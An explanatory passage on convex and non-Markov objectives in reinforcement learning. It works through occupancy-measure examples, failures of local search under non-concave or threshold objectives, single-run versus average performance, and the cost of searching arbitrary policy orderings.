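Suppose an agent in a one-state environment presses red with probability 0.8 and blue otherwise, with γ = 0.9, and F is ln λ(red) + ln λ(blue). The occupancy measure is 8 for red and 2 for blue, so the temporary rewards are 1/8 for red and 1/2 for blue, and the agent should press blue more often. When the probabilities are equal, both rewards are 1/5 and no change to the policy can increase F.

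In large environments, estimating the occupancy measure takes too many samples. Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating it by rewriting the gradient as the solution of a two-sided optimisation problem, which an algorithm can estimate from the returns of sampled episodes under different reward functions. They prove that, under their conditions, the method converges to the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. This convergence is possible because F is concave in the occupancy measure, even though the objective isn't concave in the policy.

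Without concavity, the same approach can get stuck. Let p be the probability that the shuttle arrives at 9:00 rather than 9:30, and let the objective be p² + 0.8(1 − p)², which rewards two runs for agreeing but slightly favours 9:00. Always arriving at 9:00 is worth 1, but starting from p = 0.4, small improvements lead to always arriving at 9:30, which is worth 0.8. A threshold causes a different failure. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so an agent that reaches A 30% of the time gets no indication of how to reach 50%.

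The occupancy measure is an average over infinitely many runs, which may not be what the designer cares about. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a policy optimised for infinitely many runs can do significantly worse over a few. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of them red, and makes four presses per run. The designer wants the share of red presses to be as close as possible to one half. One policy tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose a button, then presses only that button. Over infinitely many runs, its share of red presses is exactly one half. The expected gap from one half is about 0.04 after 100 runs and 0.25 after two, and the gap is always 0.5 after one.

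If only one run matters, tossing a coin before every press reduces the expected gap to 0.19, and alternating between the buttons reduces it to zero. Alternating requires the agent to remember its last press, so it is an example of the paper's point that stationary policies may not be enough for a single run. A designer who judges runs individually is again using a trajectory utility, since each run has its own gap and the policy's value is the average of those gaps.

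### Arbitrary policy orderings

An arbitrary policy ordering may have no features, derivatives or scores for an algorithm to use, in which case the algorithm can only try policies and compare them. To be certain of finding the best of n policies, it needs at least n − 1 comparisons, because each one rules out at most one policy. For the hospital robot with ten rooms and four actions, that is 1,048,575 comparisons, and each may require many runs. If the policies form a continuum, the only best policy could be the one with α = 0.37, and no finite number of random trials would be sure to find it.

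Random search gives a weaker guarantee for a finite set of policies. If an algorithm samples 459 policies at random, it has a 99% chance of including one from the top 1%, and it can then find the best of the sample with 458 comparisons. But the ordering doesn't determine how much worse that policy is than the best one in the full set, so the chosen policy might reach the charging room slightly late or never reach it.

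Changing one action at a time is more efficient when similar policies have similar ranks. For a Markov reward, such changes can improve any suboptimal policy until it is optimal, but under an arbitrary ordering the search can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. In the two rooms with red and blue buttons, suppose the designer ranks red-red first, blue-blue second, and the two mixed policies last. Changing either button from blue-blue makes things worse, so a search that starts there and accepts only improvements never reaches red-red. The theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues shows that this can't happen over a finite horizon if the agent can use its whole history and the ordering comes from a complete, transitive and consistent ranking of trajectory distributions. For other orderings, an algorithm can't guarantee that a policy is best without comparing it with all the others.
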